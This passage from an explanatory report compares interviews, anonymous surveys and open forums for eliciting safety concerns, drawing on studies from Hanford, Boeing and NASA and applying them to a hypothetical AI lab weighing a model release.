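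The figure of 18 times probably compares odds, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. If a topic came up in every interview but only one of the 12 groups, the share of interviews would be 12 times the share of groups, which is the highest ratio possible. If a topic came up in a quarter of the groups, 18 times the odds would mean it came up in 86% of the interviews. That share is between three and four times as large, which is still a big difference.

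Guest, Namey and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing focus groups and individual interviews*, found almost the opposite. They randomly assigned 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina, to a private interview or a focus group, and asked both groups the same questions about their health and when they sought care. According to FHI 360's *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*, a summary by a colleague of the researchers, 40 men had an interview and 310 joined one of 40 focus groups. The same woman ran every session.

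One question was about the most common health problems in the community. Participants named 31 different problems in the 40 interviews and 32 in the 40 groups, although the groups included almost eight times as many people.

The researchers also looked for anything highly personal, taboo, illegal or stigmatised that the men volunteered about their own lives. They found ten kinds of these disclosures, all of which came up in more groups than interviews. The difference was statistically significant for four of them. Two of the ten never came up in an interview. Mental illness came up in 15 groups and six interviews.

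These are counts of sessions, however, and a group of eight men has eight chances to produce a disclosure. In the interviews, 6 of the 40 men (15%) mentioned mental illness. If the men in the groups had been as willing to mention it, the chance of at least one mention in a group of eight would have been 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%. About 29 of the 40 groups would then have included a mention, but only 15 did. We would expect 15 if only about 6% of the men were willing to mention it.

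Six interviews is a small number, so the true share in private could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. Even at 7%, though, one would expect about 18 groups. The study therefore shows that a group session is more likely than an interview to bring out something sensitive, but not that an individual man is more likely to disclose it in a group. The figures for mental illness suggest that he is less likely to, perhaps partly because each man in a group had less time to talk.

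Much the same team repeated the comparison with women who had recently been pregnant. In *How does qualitative data collection modality affect disclosure of sensitive information*, Namey, Guest and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 171 women to 48 interviews or 24 groups. They divided the sessions equally between in-person meetings, video, live text chat, and e-mail or a message board. The women talked about medical risks in pregnancy, and the researchers again counted what the women volunteered about themselves.

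In the interviews, 14 of the 48 women (29%) said they had drunk alcohol while pregnant. The 24 groups had about five members each, and Namey and colleagues acknowledge that a group count covers several people. If women were as open in groups as in interviews, someone should have said the same in about 20 groups, and someone did in 19. Four interviewees mentioned taking medication for their mental health. At that rate, it should have come up in eight or nine groups, but it came up in 13. The numbers are too small to show that the groups encouraged disclosure, but these women don't seem to have been more guarded in front of each other.

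They found a much clearer difference in how readily women disagreed. When they asked the groups how the Zika virus affected their views on abortion, someone contradicted an earlier speaker in one of the six in-person groups, three of the six video groups, and 10 of the 12 groups across the two text-based formats. One woman in a video group said it was hard to share opposing views even though she would probably never see the others again.

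Typing may help people state opinions when they expect disapproval, as these women did, without making them more likely to mention facts that others lack. That would explain why talking through a computer made no difference in the review of split information by Lu and colleagues, which was about sharing facts. Text may also have made it easier to say nothing, since 12 of the 71 women in the text-based groups skipped the question and none of the 27 who met in person did, though that difference could be chance.

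### Reasons the results might differ

The way researchers count explains part of the conflict, as the calculations for Durham show, but it can't explain all of it. If Kaplowitz also counted sessions, the groups in Mexico had the same built-in advantage and still did much worse.

The topic and who else is present probably matter more. The men in Durham were talking about their own health, and once one man mentioned a problem, another could say he had it too. The interviewer was a white woman, so a private interview meant talking to an outsider, whereas most of the listeners in a group were other African American men. Around the lagoon, a sensitive remark about a shared resource could easily be about what the neighbours were doing to it, and the residents would have to go on living near each other afterwards. None of these studies varied how well participants knew each other, so this explanation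 is a guess, but it fits both results.

*Comparing focus group and individual responses on sensitive topics* (2010) gives the guess some support, and its participants are closer to a technical workforce. It compared what 55 water decision-makers in Phoenix, Arizona, said in focus groups and wrote in questionnaires. The sensitive subjects were competence, risk and gatekeeping. On moderately sensitive subjects, the answers were similar. On very sensitive ones, people volunteered less in a group if they had no compelling reason to risk stigma, but more if they saw a chance to exchange important information or solve a pressing problem.

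The engineer who knows about the open internet route could be in either position. If she thinks a colleague at the meeting can close the route, she has a reason to raise it there. If the route is open because that colleague ignored the rules, she would be questioning his competence in front of everyone, and would probably rather write it down. The experiments on group discussion suggest the same thing, but the Phoenix study found it among professionals discussing their own field.

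### Employees at a high-tech company

In *Evaluating an mHealth App for Health and Well-Being at Work* (2018), de Korte, Wiezer and colleagues compared interviews and groups at a workplace where the employer had offered staff a phone app that tracked their sleep, stress and exercise. They interviewed 22 employees by telephone and met 15 others in three groups, covering the same topics. They didn't assign people at random, and offered an interview to anyone who turned down a group, for example because the time didn't suit them.

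The researchers had read that private interviews handle privacy and ethical issues better than groups do, but they found no sign of this. They judged that employees felt free to speak in both settings, and the published counts fit that view. About 5% of the remarks in the interviews and 6% in the groups were about the security of personal data. Across all subjects, 36% of the remarks were negative in both settings.

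The two settings still produced different material. Interviewees talked more about how the company had introduced the app, and people in groups talked more about whether it worked. The researchers thought the level of detail was similar.

The study also allows a rough comparison of the time each method took. Interviews lasted up to an hour and group sessions an hour and a half, so each method took about 22 hours of employees' time. The interviews produced 785 remarks and the groups 266. The groups took far less of the researchers' time, but because both researchers attended every session, the groups produced about 30 remarks per researcher-hour, compared with about 36 for the interviews. Counting the time spent on scheduling and transcription would change these figures, and a long list of remarks may contain few distinct points.

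It's encouraging that employees could criticise, in front of colleagues, something their employer had given them. But a complaint about battery life is very different from saying that a manager approved a release too early. Nobody at the meeting had a career that depended on the app, the developers weren't there, and the staff had volunteered for the study.

### Hospital patients

Only one of these experiments asked about safety concerns directly, and it asked patients. O'Hara, Armitage and colleagues (2017), in *How might health services capture patient-reported safety concerns in a hospital setting?*, tried three methods with 178 patients on nine hospital wards over three months. They randomly assigned each ward one method: a bedside interview, a paper form or a hotline that patients could call.

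| | Bedside interview | Paper form | Hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns per patient | 1.91 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Patients who raised at least one | 64% | 41% | 19% |
| Concerns per patient who raised any | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The last row, which is the first divided by the second, shows that the interviewers got more people to say something and got a little more out of each. The hotline did worst even though the researchers had asked patients to use it. A hotline that staff have to remember for themselves would presumably do even worse.

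Reviewers then decided which concerns met the hospital's definition of a patient safety incident, and doctors rated how serious and preventable those incidents were. The three methods did not differ significantly on these measures. The interviews may have mostly added smaller worries that a patient wouldn't bother to write down, such as noise at night or a slow answer to a call bell. Incidents may also have been too rare for a pilot study of 178 people to detect a difference. Only nine wards were randomised, so one unusually good or bad ward could easily have affected the result. O'Hara and colleagues conclude that bedside interviews are probably the most effective way to gather concerns. That is true of the number of concerns, but the study did not establish it for serious ones.

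Patients resemble engineers in that they see the work up close, depend on the people they would be criticising, and may doubt that anyone wants to hear their concerns. But patients go home after a few days, don't need a good reference from the ward sister, and have more time to talk than engineers working to a deadline. The biggest difference is that an engineer can often explain why a checking system failed, while a patient can usually report only that nobody checked her wristband. Interviews might therefore add more in a technical workplace than they did on the wards, because there is more to ask about. The ranking of the three methods may well carry over, but the size of the gaps between them probably won't.

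### Software engineers

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, used a survey and interviews to study the ethical concerns of software engineers. The survey asked whether people had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, without defining "ethical". The researchers advertised it on Twitter, programming message boards and the blog of the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. They received 115 responses and then interviewed 21 of the respondents, usually for about 40 minutes.

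The survey showed the range of concerns. Seventeen people wrote about military uses of their work, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. Only a few described a fault that could hurt someone.

The interviews showed the order of events and how people knew what they claimed to know. One engineer who had worked on telecommunications software worried that it helped a government agency spy on people. He explained in the interview that he and others had inferred this from what the device did and who the main client was. The inference may have been good, but in a count of people worried about surveillance it would look the same as something an engineer had seen for himself.

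Another interviewee had noticed a problem in software that simulated construction cranes. There had recently been several well-known crane accidents, so his employer took the report seriously, investigated, and traced the problem to a data entry error. The same person had objected to a feature that rounded off property locations, which would have denied some people insurance. An engineer at a payday lender thought the whole business was wrong and told the researchers it was "not really a concern you can raise". The researchers found that concerns were harder to resolve the more they challenged the organisation's goals.

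The survey and interviews broadly agree, but this is weak evidence that either is accurate, because the interviewees were survey respondents. Nobody checked their accounts with their employers, and the crane problem is a rare case where an investigation confirmed the engineer's report. Widder and colleagues also say they can't tell from their results how common any concern is, because they had asked for people with concerns.

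Another survey comes closer to measuring that. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that over half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The research firm RIWI ran the survey in 2024 for scholars in Oslo. However, a developer who regrets helping to make a game addictive would count the same as one who regrets shipping software that controls a crane, so someone would have to ask the developers what they regretted.

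### The Hanford waste treatment plant

At Hanford, in Washington state, the US Department of Energy is building a plant to turn radioactive waste from nuclear weapons production into glass. Walter Tamosaitis, a senior engineer for one of the contractors, lost his post on the project in 2010 after raising technical concerns. He wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body. Several investigators then used different methods to question the workforce.

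The board interviewed 45 witnesses and read more than 30,000 pages of documents, according to EHS Today's *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has ‘Atmosphere Adverse’ to Safety*. It concluded that employees feared punishment if they raised safety concerns, and that the behaviour of managers at both the department and its contractors discouraged timely reporting. In November 2011 another assessment team reported finding no widespread evidence of an atmosphere adverse to safety. The team thought people could raise issues well enough, but the project was persistently slow to resolve them.

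The U.S. Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Assessment, Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2012) describes the second assessment of the plant by the department's own investigators as a follow-up to their October 2010 review. According to the Office of Enforcement and Oversight's *Assessment of the Nuclear Safety Culture and Management of Nuclear Safety Concerns* (2012), this time they combined a survey, focus groups and interviews with standard questions, following a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure. They reported in January 2012 that staff at the department's local office didn't fear retaliation but were unwilling to challenge management decisions openly, or unsure whether they could. They also found that fear of retaliation kept some groups at Bechtel, the main contractor, from pointing out problems.

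These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a project has 2,000 staff, and 40 of them work for a manager who punishes bad news. A survey would find that the other 98% have nothing to fear from him, and an investigator could truthfully write that fear isn't widespread. But if those 40 people design the tanks, their answers may matter most. Because the board started from one engineer's complaint, it was likely to reach such a group quickly, but also to hear from more unhappy people than a random sample would include. Its interviews are therefore poor evidence of how widespread the problem was.

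Press and politicians could interpret the surveys very differently. *DOE: Safety culture needs improvement*, a news report, began by saying that most workers thought the plant's safety culture was strong, though some worried about retaliation. After a later follow-up, Senator Ron Wyden, who had criticised the project for years, said that 70% of the department's own staff on the project felt unable to speak out freely about safety problems, according to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Vol. 25 No. 26*. A figure like this can depend on whether neutral answers are counted as feeling unable to speak, so a reader would want to see the question and the full breakdown of answers.

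Later events supported the engineers on the technical issues. In 2012 the department suspended much of the construction work on the building where the waste is first processed because of unsolved problems, including how to keep the waste properly mixed, one of the subjects Tamosaitis had raised. It's harder to say who was right about fear. The company that had taken over his employer paid $4.1 million in 2015 to settle his lawsuit, but a settlement is not an admission. The department's combined assessment has probably held up best, because it identified who was afraid and what each group found difficult, while the others gave a single verdict on the whole site.

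### Boeing's survey and the expert panel

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. In November 2016, while Boeing was finishing the 737 MAX, it surveyed these employees about pressure from the rest of the company. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which published them in its 2020 report on the aircraft. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about what would happen if they reported it.

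After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, Congress ordered an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture, including how the company manages the employees who act for the FAA. The panel's February 2024 report drew on seven surveys, more than 250 interviews and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents.

The panel that reviewed Boeing found that senior management and the rest of the company saw the safety culture differently, and that employees still hesitated to report concerns because they feared retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit to protect the people in it. The panel thought this had helped, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about salaries and about whom to lay off first. Employees were also confused about which reporting channel to use.

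The two inquiries were more than seven years apart, and many of the people must have changed, so the panel wasn't checking the survey's figures. But both found that people whose job was to say no to Boeing were worried about doing so. The survey showed that this worry was common, at least among those who replied. The panel's broader inquiry identified how a manager could still punish someone after the reorganisation, which gives Boeing something specific to change. The FAA also supported the general picture in 2020, when it proposed a fine over allegations that Boeing managers had put undue pressure on such employees at the company's South Carolina factory.

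The survey could not have alerted Boeing to the problem with MCAS, because its questions were about pressure rather than hazards. But a Boeing engineer had already asked, in a December 2015 e-mail that the House committee also published, whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. An interviewer who asked engineers what they were unsure about might have heard the same question. She might also have heard that colleagues had looked into it and were satisfied, in which case the interview's usefulness would have depended on whether she asked to see their analysis.

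A 39% share should still have been enough to make Boeing investigate. It meant that hearing no objections from these employees was weak evidence that they had none.

### Pilots' reports and NASA's survey

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System depends on people coming forward. It can show that a hazard exists, but not how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many pilots stay silent. NASA therefore started a survey in 2001, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). Interviewers phoned randomly selected pilots, promised them confidentiality, and asked how much they had flown recently and how many times they had experienced each event on a long list, such as hitting a bird or nearly colliding with another aircraft. By the end of 2004, the interviewers had talked to roughly 24,000 pilots, most of whom flew for airlines.

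NASA didn't publish the results. When the Associated Press asked for them, the agency refused, partly because releasing them might damage public confidence in the airlines. In October 2007 the Associated Press reported, citing someone familiar with the data, that pilots had described at least twice as many bird strikes, near collisions in the air and runway conflicts as other government monitoring had recorded. After a congressional hearing, NASA released an edited version of the data on December 31.

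A gap of this kind can appear even when both sources are compiled carefully. Suppose 1,000 near collisions happen in a year, each involving two aircraft with two pilots. If one in four events leads to a voluntary report, the reporting system records 250. A survey of a tenth of all pilots would collect about 400 accounts. Multiplying by ten gives 4,000, which is 16 times the number of reports and four times the number of events. An analyst has to divide by four to get the number of events, because each one involves four pilots, and forgetting to do so could cause needless alarm. Pilots may also count an event from last winter as recent, because striking events feel closer than they are.

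Two reviews in 2009 differed somewhat on the survey's quality. The Government Accountability Office thought NASA had designed it appropriately, though sampling and other problems complicated the analysis. A National Research Council committee was more critical. It found implausibly high answers and questions that lumped different events together, and it didn't think the released data could support reliable estimates of rates or trends.

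So neither source has been clearly confirmed on how often these events happen. For some events, such as near collisions, analysts could have compared the survey with radar records and learned how far to trust it on the rest. NASA spent years and millions of dollars collecting answers, but stopped before anyone established how reliable they were. The voluntary reports are still useful, because an analyst who wants to know why two aircraft came so close can read what one of the pilots wrote.

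### The three methods side by side

The table is based on these comparisons and the earlier evidence about each method. "Experimental" means that researchers randomly assigned people to a method or condition. "Observational" means that they compared or described what happened without random assignment. "Professional judgement" means that the entry is based on experience and reasoning. The entry on what people will disclose in interviews uses the per-person calculations for Durham and for the women who had been pregnant. None of the experimental entries comes from engineers reporting a hazard at work.

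| | One-to-one interview | Anonymous survey | Open forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | More topics per person than a group (experimental) | Can reach everybody, including the one person who knows (professional judgement) | About as many topics per session as an interview with one person (experimental) |
| Detail | Shows what happened and how the person knows (observational) | Comments are often a sentence or two (observational) | Similar to interviews in the one workplace comparison (observational) |
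| Sensitivity | People seemed more open than in groups in one trial and about as open in another (experimental) | Students admitted cheating far more often than when promised only confidentiality (experimental) | People hold back on very sensitive subjects unless talking could solve a problem (observational) |
| Verifiability | The asker can find out where to look (professional judgement) | A vague comment may leave nine environments to check (professional judgement) | A colleague may be able to check at once (professional judgement) |
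| Cost | Up to an hour of the asker's time per person, but many remarks for each hour of staff time (observational) | Little per person, apart from reading the comments (professional judgement) | Few hours for the asker, but fewer remarks for each hour of staff time (observational) |

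## Choosing and combining methods for one organisation

Suppose an AI laboratory with 200 technical staff has six weeks to decide whether to release a new model. Three of its engineers know that a test environment has an open route to the internet, and none of them has reported it. Before deciding, the managers want to ask staff about safety concerns. They can interview 20 people, survey everyone, hold a large meeting, or combine these methods.

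### The chance of hearing about a hazard

Let *k* be the number of people who know about the route, *r* the chance that the lab asks any one of them and gets an answer, and *d* the chance that she discloses the route when asked. A particular engineer then mentions it with probability *r* × *d*. If the engineers act independently, the chance that all of them fail to mention it is (1 − *r* × *d*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one of them mentions it is:

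1 − (1 − *r* × *d*)ᵏ

The table applies this to the three engineers. All the values of *r* and *d* are invented.

| Method | *r* | *d* | Chance that a given engineer mentions the route | Chance that at least one of the three does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 interviews with people picked at random | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6% | 17% |
| Survey of all 200 staff | 0.6 | 0.3 | 18% | 45% |
| Open forum | 0.7 | 0.05 | 3.5% | 10% |

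The survey does best because it reaches six times as many people as the interviews, even though each person is half as likely to disclose the route. The forum reaches the most people but does worst because hardly anyone who knows about the route is willing to mention it there.

A lab can estimate *r* from the response to its last survey, but it can't observe *d*, because it doesn't know what people kept to themselves. Nobody has measured *d* for engineers with safety concerns, so pessimistic values are worth trying. If staff doubted that the survey was anonymous and *d* fell to 0.1, the survey would do no better than the interviews.

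### Interviewing the closest team

The interviews do badly in the table because the lab picks people at random, and most of them have never used the test environment. If the three engineers instead belong to a team of 25 who run the lab's test environments, and the lab holds all 20 interviews within that team, *r* rises to 0.8. The chance of hearing about the route then rises from 17% to 86%, compared with 45% for the survey. People in that team may be more guarded, since one of them may have caused the fault, but even if *d* fell to 0.3, the chance would be 56%.

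This only works if the lab picks the right team, because the 20 interviews will miss all three engineers if they work somewhere else. With *d* at 0.6, interviewing one team beats the survey only if the lab has a better than even chance of picking the right one. That seems likely for an open internet route, because test environments are an obvious place to look. It is less likely for a hazard nobody has imagined, which is a good reason to survey everyone as well.

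The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes safety standards for the nuclear industry, has a guide for organisations that want to examine their own safety culture (the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much attention safety gets). The guide, *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016), suggests interviewing 5–10% of the people concerned (10 to 20 at the lab), including some close to the issue. It also recommends surveying everyone if possible, and otherwise a random sample of at least 20%.

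A 20% sample may be enough to describe a culture but is a poor way to find a rare hazard. If the lab surveyed only 40 people and the same share answered, *r* would fall to 0.12 and the chance of hearing about the route from 45% to about 10%.

### Why the formula fails in a forum

The formula assumes that each engineer decides independently whether to speak. In a meeting, all three can see the same manager frown when somebody mentions a delay, and they may all keep quiet as a result. Suppose that in one meeting out of 20 the mood is open enough that anyone who knows about the route would mention it, and in the other 19 nobody would. Each engineer's average chance of disclosing it is still 5%, but the chance that the route comes up falls from 10% to about 5%, so it helps little that three people know about it.

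A forum can also do better than the formula predicts. A colleague who has never heard of the route might mention a strange log entry and prompt one of the three to explain it. The other two may then add details. Their support doesn't change whether the route comes up, but it makes the concern harder to dismiss.

Answers to surveys and interviews can depend on each other too. If a rumour spreads that managers can trace the survey, all three engineers may leave the comment box empty. The percentages are best used to compare plans, not as estimates of the lab's real chances.

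### What silence is worth

The managers also need to know how much hearing nothing should reassure them. Suppose they initially think there is an even chance that a hazard like this exists and is known to three people. If the survey turns up nothing, the chance is still a little over a third, because the survey would miss such a hazard 55% of the time.

Using both methods helps a good deal. If the lab surveys everyone and also interviews 20 people in the right team, it has a 92% chance of hearing about the route if it exists, provided the two methods work independently. If neither method turned up a report, the managers' estimate of the chance that the route exists would fall from 50% to about 7%. In practice, someone too frightened to answer a survey may also be too frightened to talk to an interviewer, so the remaining chance is probably higher than 7%.

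### Two ways to order the methods

The lab could start with a survey, use interviews to follow up on the answers, and then hold a forum. Or it could start with interviews and use them to write the survey. The table shows how each plan might fit into six weeks.

| Week | Survey, interviews, forum | Interviews, then survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write and test the survey | Interview staff |
| 2 | Survey open | Finish the interviews and write the survey |
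| 3 | Survey open | Test the survey and send it out |
| 4 | Interview the teams that the survey points to | Survey open |
| 5 | Hold a forum on the concerns so far | Close the survey and read the comments |
| 6 | Finish the checks, report back and decide | Check the concerns, report back and decide |

Starting with a survey helps the lab choose whom to interview. If two comments mention test environments, the interviewer knows which team to visit, and she can talk to the whole team without trying to find out who wrote them. The forum comes last because people who have heard their colleagues' opinions may adjust their own. By then the lab also has a list of concerns to discuss, so nobody has to be the first to raise one. The drawback is that the lab has to guess what to ask in the survey, though an open-ended question reduces this problem.

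Starting with interviews produces a better survey. The interviewer learns what the engineers call each environment and which problems come up often. The survey can then show how many people share a worry. But a survey question about a hazard that only one interviewee mentioned could reveal who raised it. The results also arrive about a week before the decision, which may be too late to fix anything difficult. This order suits a lab that wants to know how widespread its problems are and has several months to find out.

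The IAEA's guide advises organisations to use five methods (document reviews, questionnaires, observations, focus groups and interviews) in parallel and independently, rather than in sequence. The assessment team analyses the results of each method separately before comparing them, and may then hold a few more interviews or focus groups. This makes an early finding less likely to influence everything that follows. For example, if survey responses raise concerns about the test environments, an interviewer who knows this may ask about little else and then report that the interviews confirmed the survey.

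This advice is sensible for an organisation trying to describe its culture, but it rests on expert opinion rather than on trials comparing different orders. *A Guide to Safety Culture Evaluation* (2015), from EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, also covers questionnaires, interviews and focus groups. Combining methods is popular, but that doesn't show which combination finds the most hazards.

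With six weeks, the lab should probably start the survey and the interviews together. It can write and test a short survey with an open question in a few days, while an interviewer from outside the management chain begins with the team that runs the test environments. The survey and interview teams shouldn't share findings until the survey closes at the end of week three. But if anyone reports something that could cause harm now, the people responsible should hear about it that day, as the IAEA also advises. In week four the interviewer can visit any other teams that the survey points to, and in week five the lab can hold the forum.

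### How Anthropic paired a survey with interviews

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a study of how the company's engineers and researchers used its AI model, Claude. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of them and interviewed 53 of the 132 in depth. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. The study was about work rather than safety, but it shows what each source can add.

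The survey asked how Claude had affected the time people spent on different kinds of task. On average they spent a little less, but some spent much more. Some of these people had to clean up code that Claude had written, while one said that Claude helped them persist with tasks they would previously have given up on. The ratings alone therefore couldn't show whether the extra time was a problem or a benefit.

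The interviews also revealed a safety concern that would be hard to find in ratings of time and output. Engineers need coding skills to check Claude's work, but they may lose those skills if they leave most of the coding to Claude. One person worried much more about this oversight problem than about their own abilities. One remark doesn't show how common the worry is, but a later survey could measure that.

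Anthropic could check some of what people said against the transcripts. In August, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input averaged about 21 per transcript, up from about 10 in February, which fits the engineers' accounts of handing over more work. Similarly, the lab's network logs might show whether anything has used the open route, whatever staff say about it.

The weakest part of the study is how Anthropic chose participants. It posted the survey on several Slack channels and got 68 responses. It also messaged 207 people in 20 teams, of whom 64 (31%) responded. It then interviewed the first 53 people who responded, though it could have picked 53 of the 132 at random in a few minutes. People who reply quickly are probably more interested in the subject or less busy than their colleagues, so the interviews are likely to share any bias in the survey.

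The answers weren't anonymous either, and Anthropic acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. But knowing who gave each answer makes it easy to interview people about what they wrote. A lab that wants an anonymous survey could end it with a link to a separate page where anyone can book an interview. Nervous staff would be less likely to book, so the lab should also invite some people at random.

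### When the methods disagree

Suppose two survey comments at the lab mention an unsealed environment, but none of the 20 interviewees does and nobody raises it at the forum. Someone should still check the environments, because the number of people who mention a hazard doesn't determine whether it exists. The interviewer may not have met anyone who knew about it, and people at the forum may have been afraid to speak.

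If staff mention a hazard in interviews but not in the survey, the lab should first check the survey's wording. Engineers may not have thought of a test environment as a "system", or the people who knew about the hazard may not have replied. If staff raise a concern through both private methods but not at the forum, fear is a plausible explanation, but the forum may also have run out of time.

Opinions need more care, since the lab may have nothing to inspect. Suppose 30% of survey respondents think the lab is releasing the model too early, but only three of the 20 interviewees (15%) do. If the true share is 30%, a random group of 20 would include three or fewer people with this view roughly one time in ten, so chance could explain the difference. The lab should also consider whether people with this view were more willing to answer the survey, or whether interviewees softened their opinions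 in front of another person. Averaging the two figures would hide these possibilities.

In an example from the IAEA, staff give their plant 6.7 out of 7 for following procedures, but the plant's investigations keep finding that people broke them. In focus groups, staff say that some procedures are hard to use or missing. They may sincerely consider themselves careful because they rely on their expertise, and see little need to keep the procedure in front of them. The combined results are more useful than any one of them because they suggest rewriting the procedures before telling anyone to follow them.

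The guide also includes a fictional case, Plant X, in which young workers think colleagues don't share important information, while managers are confident that everyone gets what they need. The analyst is about to write that older staff are protecting their jobs, then realises that the young workers may not know whom to ask. He records the difference in views and waits to explain it until the team has compared it with the other results. The lab could do the same if managers and engineers disagree about whether there is enough time for testing.

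### Merging duplicates

By the end of week five, after the forum, the lab may have 150 comments, many of them about the same few problems. It has to combine them without losing a hazard that only one person mentioned. Consider these three:

- "A test environment isn't properly sealed." (survey)
- "The evaluation cluster could reach an outside website in March." (interview)
- "Has anyone reviewed the network rules since the move?" (forum)

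Three comments about open network routes, one each from the survey, an interview and the forum, could describe one route or three different ones. If the lab groups them under "network security", closes the route in the evaluation cluster and marks the whole group as fixed, a route in another environment may stay open. The comments could also all come from one engineer, so the lab should count mentions rather than people unless it knows who said what.

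A safer approach is to record each comment on its own line, with its exact words and the method that produced it. Somebody who knows the systems then links lines that may be related, but merges them only after checking that they describe the same fault in the same place. Merging two different faults could leave one of them unfixed, which is worse than the hour somebody may waste on a duplicate.

The IAEA's approach to combining results is better suited to assessing culture than to identifying hazards. The IAEA tells reviewers to look for themes in each method's results, combine them into broader themes, and avoid giving one finding too much weight. In its example, one focus group makes "many complaints about time pressure or poor planning", but the combined themes are subcultures, poor coordination between departments, and a lack of inclusion and mentoring. None of them covers time pressure,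 which is probably what a manager about to approve a release most needs to hear about.

For this reason, the lab needs two documents. One can describe common themes, such as pressure from deadlines, and say how often they came up. The other should list every specific hazard, including those mentioned only once, along with who is checking it and what they have found. Before the release decision, the managers should see which hazards are still open and the objections to the release itself, in the staff's own words where this wouldn't identify anyone.

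### Reporting back

Staff will judge the next survey partly by what happened after this one. Suppose the lab closes the open route and tells everyone, and a year later the survey's *r* has risen from 0.6 to 0.75 and *d* from 0.3 to 0.4. The chance of hearing about a similar hazard would rise from 45% to 66%. If staff instead hear nothing, and *r* falls to 0.4 and *d* to 0.2, it would fall to 22%. These numbers are invented too, but Tucker and Singer's hospital trial suggests that asking for concerns and then doing too little about them can make staff more pessimistic.

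The IAEA advises presenting the results to management first, in a workshop where managers can discuss them. Managers then lead meetings with the rest of the staff, with help from the assessment team. The IAEA favours conversation over sending out a final report, and recommends that shift workers and contractors hear the results too. It also suggests asking staff whether the findings match their experience, and involving the affected groups before deciding on a plan of action.

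The lab can't wait for a workshop before closing an internet route, but it can follow this advice for slower problems such as deadlines. In week six, before the decision, it could give all staff a list of the concerns with one of three replies next to each:

- The lab has fixed the problem.
- Somebody is still checking, and staff will hear the result by a stated date.
- The lab has decided not to act, for a stated reason.

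The third reply is the hardest to write and probably builds the most trust. An engineer who thinks the release is too early may still disagree after reading the managers' reasons, but she will know they considered her objection. The lab should describe a hazard only in general terms until it is resolved, and should reword anything that could reveal who raised the concern.

The managers also have to avoid looking for someone to blame. If they use the results to find out who left the route open, the three engineers will learn that silence was safer. The IAEA recommends a follow-up after 6 to 18 months to see whether the actions worked. Six months seems better for an AI lab, because after 18 months the lab may have replaced both the model and the test environments.

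### How an outsider can judge the exercise

An outsider usually sees only what the organisation publishes, but can still learn a lot from it. The table lists what to look for and applies the list to Anthropic's August 2025 study.

| What to look for | Why it matters | The August 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked, and who could see the answers | People may hold back from someone with power over them | Anthropic's own researchers asked, and the answers weren't anonymous |
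| How many people were invited and how many answered | The people who stayed away may think differently | 31% of those messaged directly; no rate for the Slack posts |
| The exact wording | A question can suggest its own answer | Anthropic says that it is sharing the survey questions |
| What happened to dissenting answers | Leaving them out, or following up only on them, can change the result | It quotes people who disagree and doesn't mention changing any answers |
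| What the organisation did next | Staff may stop answering if nothing happens | It said it was discussing the findings with staff and expected to share firmer plans in 2026 |

The IAEA regards a response rate below 70% as a threat to a questionnaire's validity. The example lab's 60% is below that threshold, so its managers shouldn't claim that most staff support the release just because most respondents do. But a low rate doesn't make a specific warning less credible. If only ten people answer and one describes an open internet route, the lab still has to check it.

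A summary that reports complete agreement deserves scrutiny, particularly if it omits the first answers. Readers could question Anthropic's "0 of 16" for Claude Opus 4.6 only because the company had also published the first answers. The IAEA's sample report has a section for anomalies, inconsistencies and contradictions, and if that section is empty in a report on 200 people, the report is probably incomplete.

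It also helps to distinguish a company's whistleblowing policy from how it has treated people who speak up. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies partly on both. It scores Meta's policy reasonably well but concludes that the company undermines that policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey, so its grades can be disputed. Only three of the index's 37 indicators concern whistleblowing, and a company could score well on them without asking its engineers about their safety concerns.
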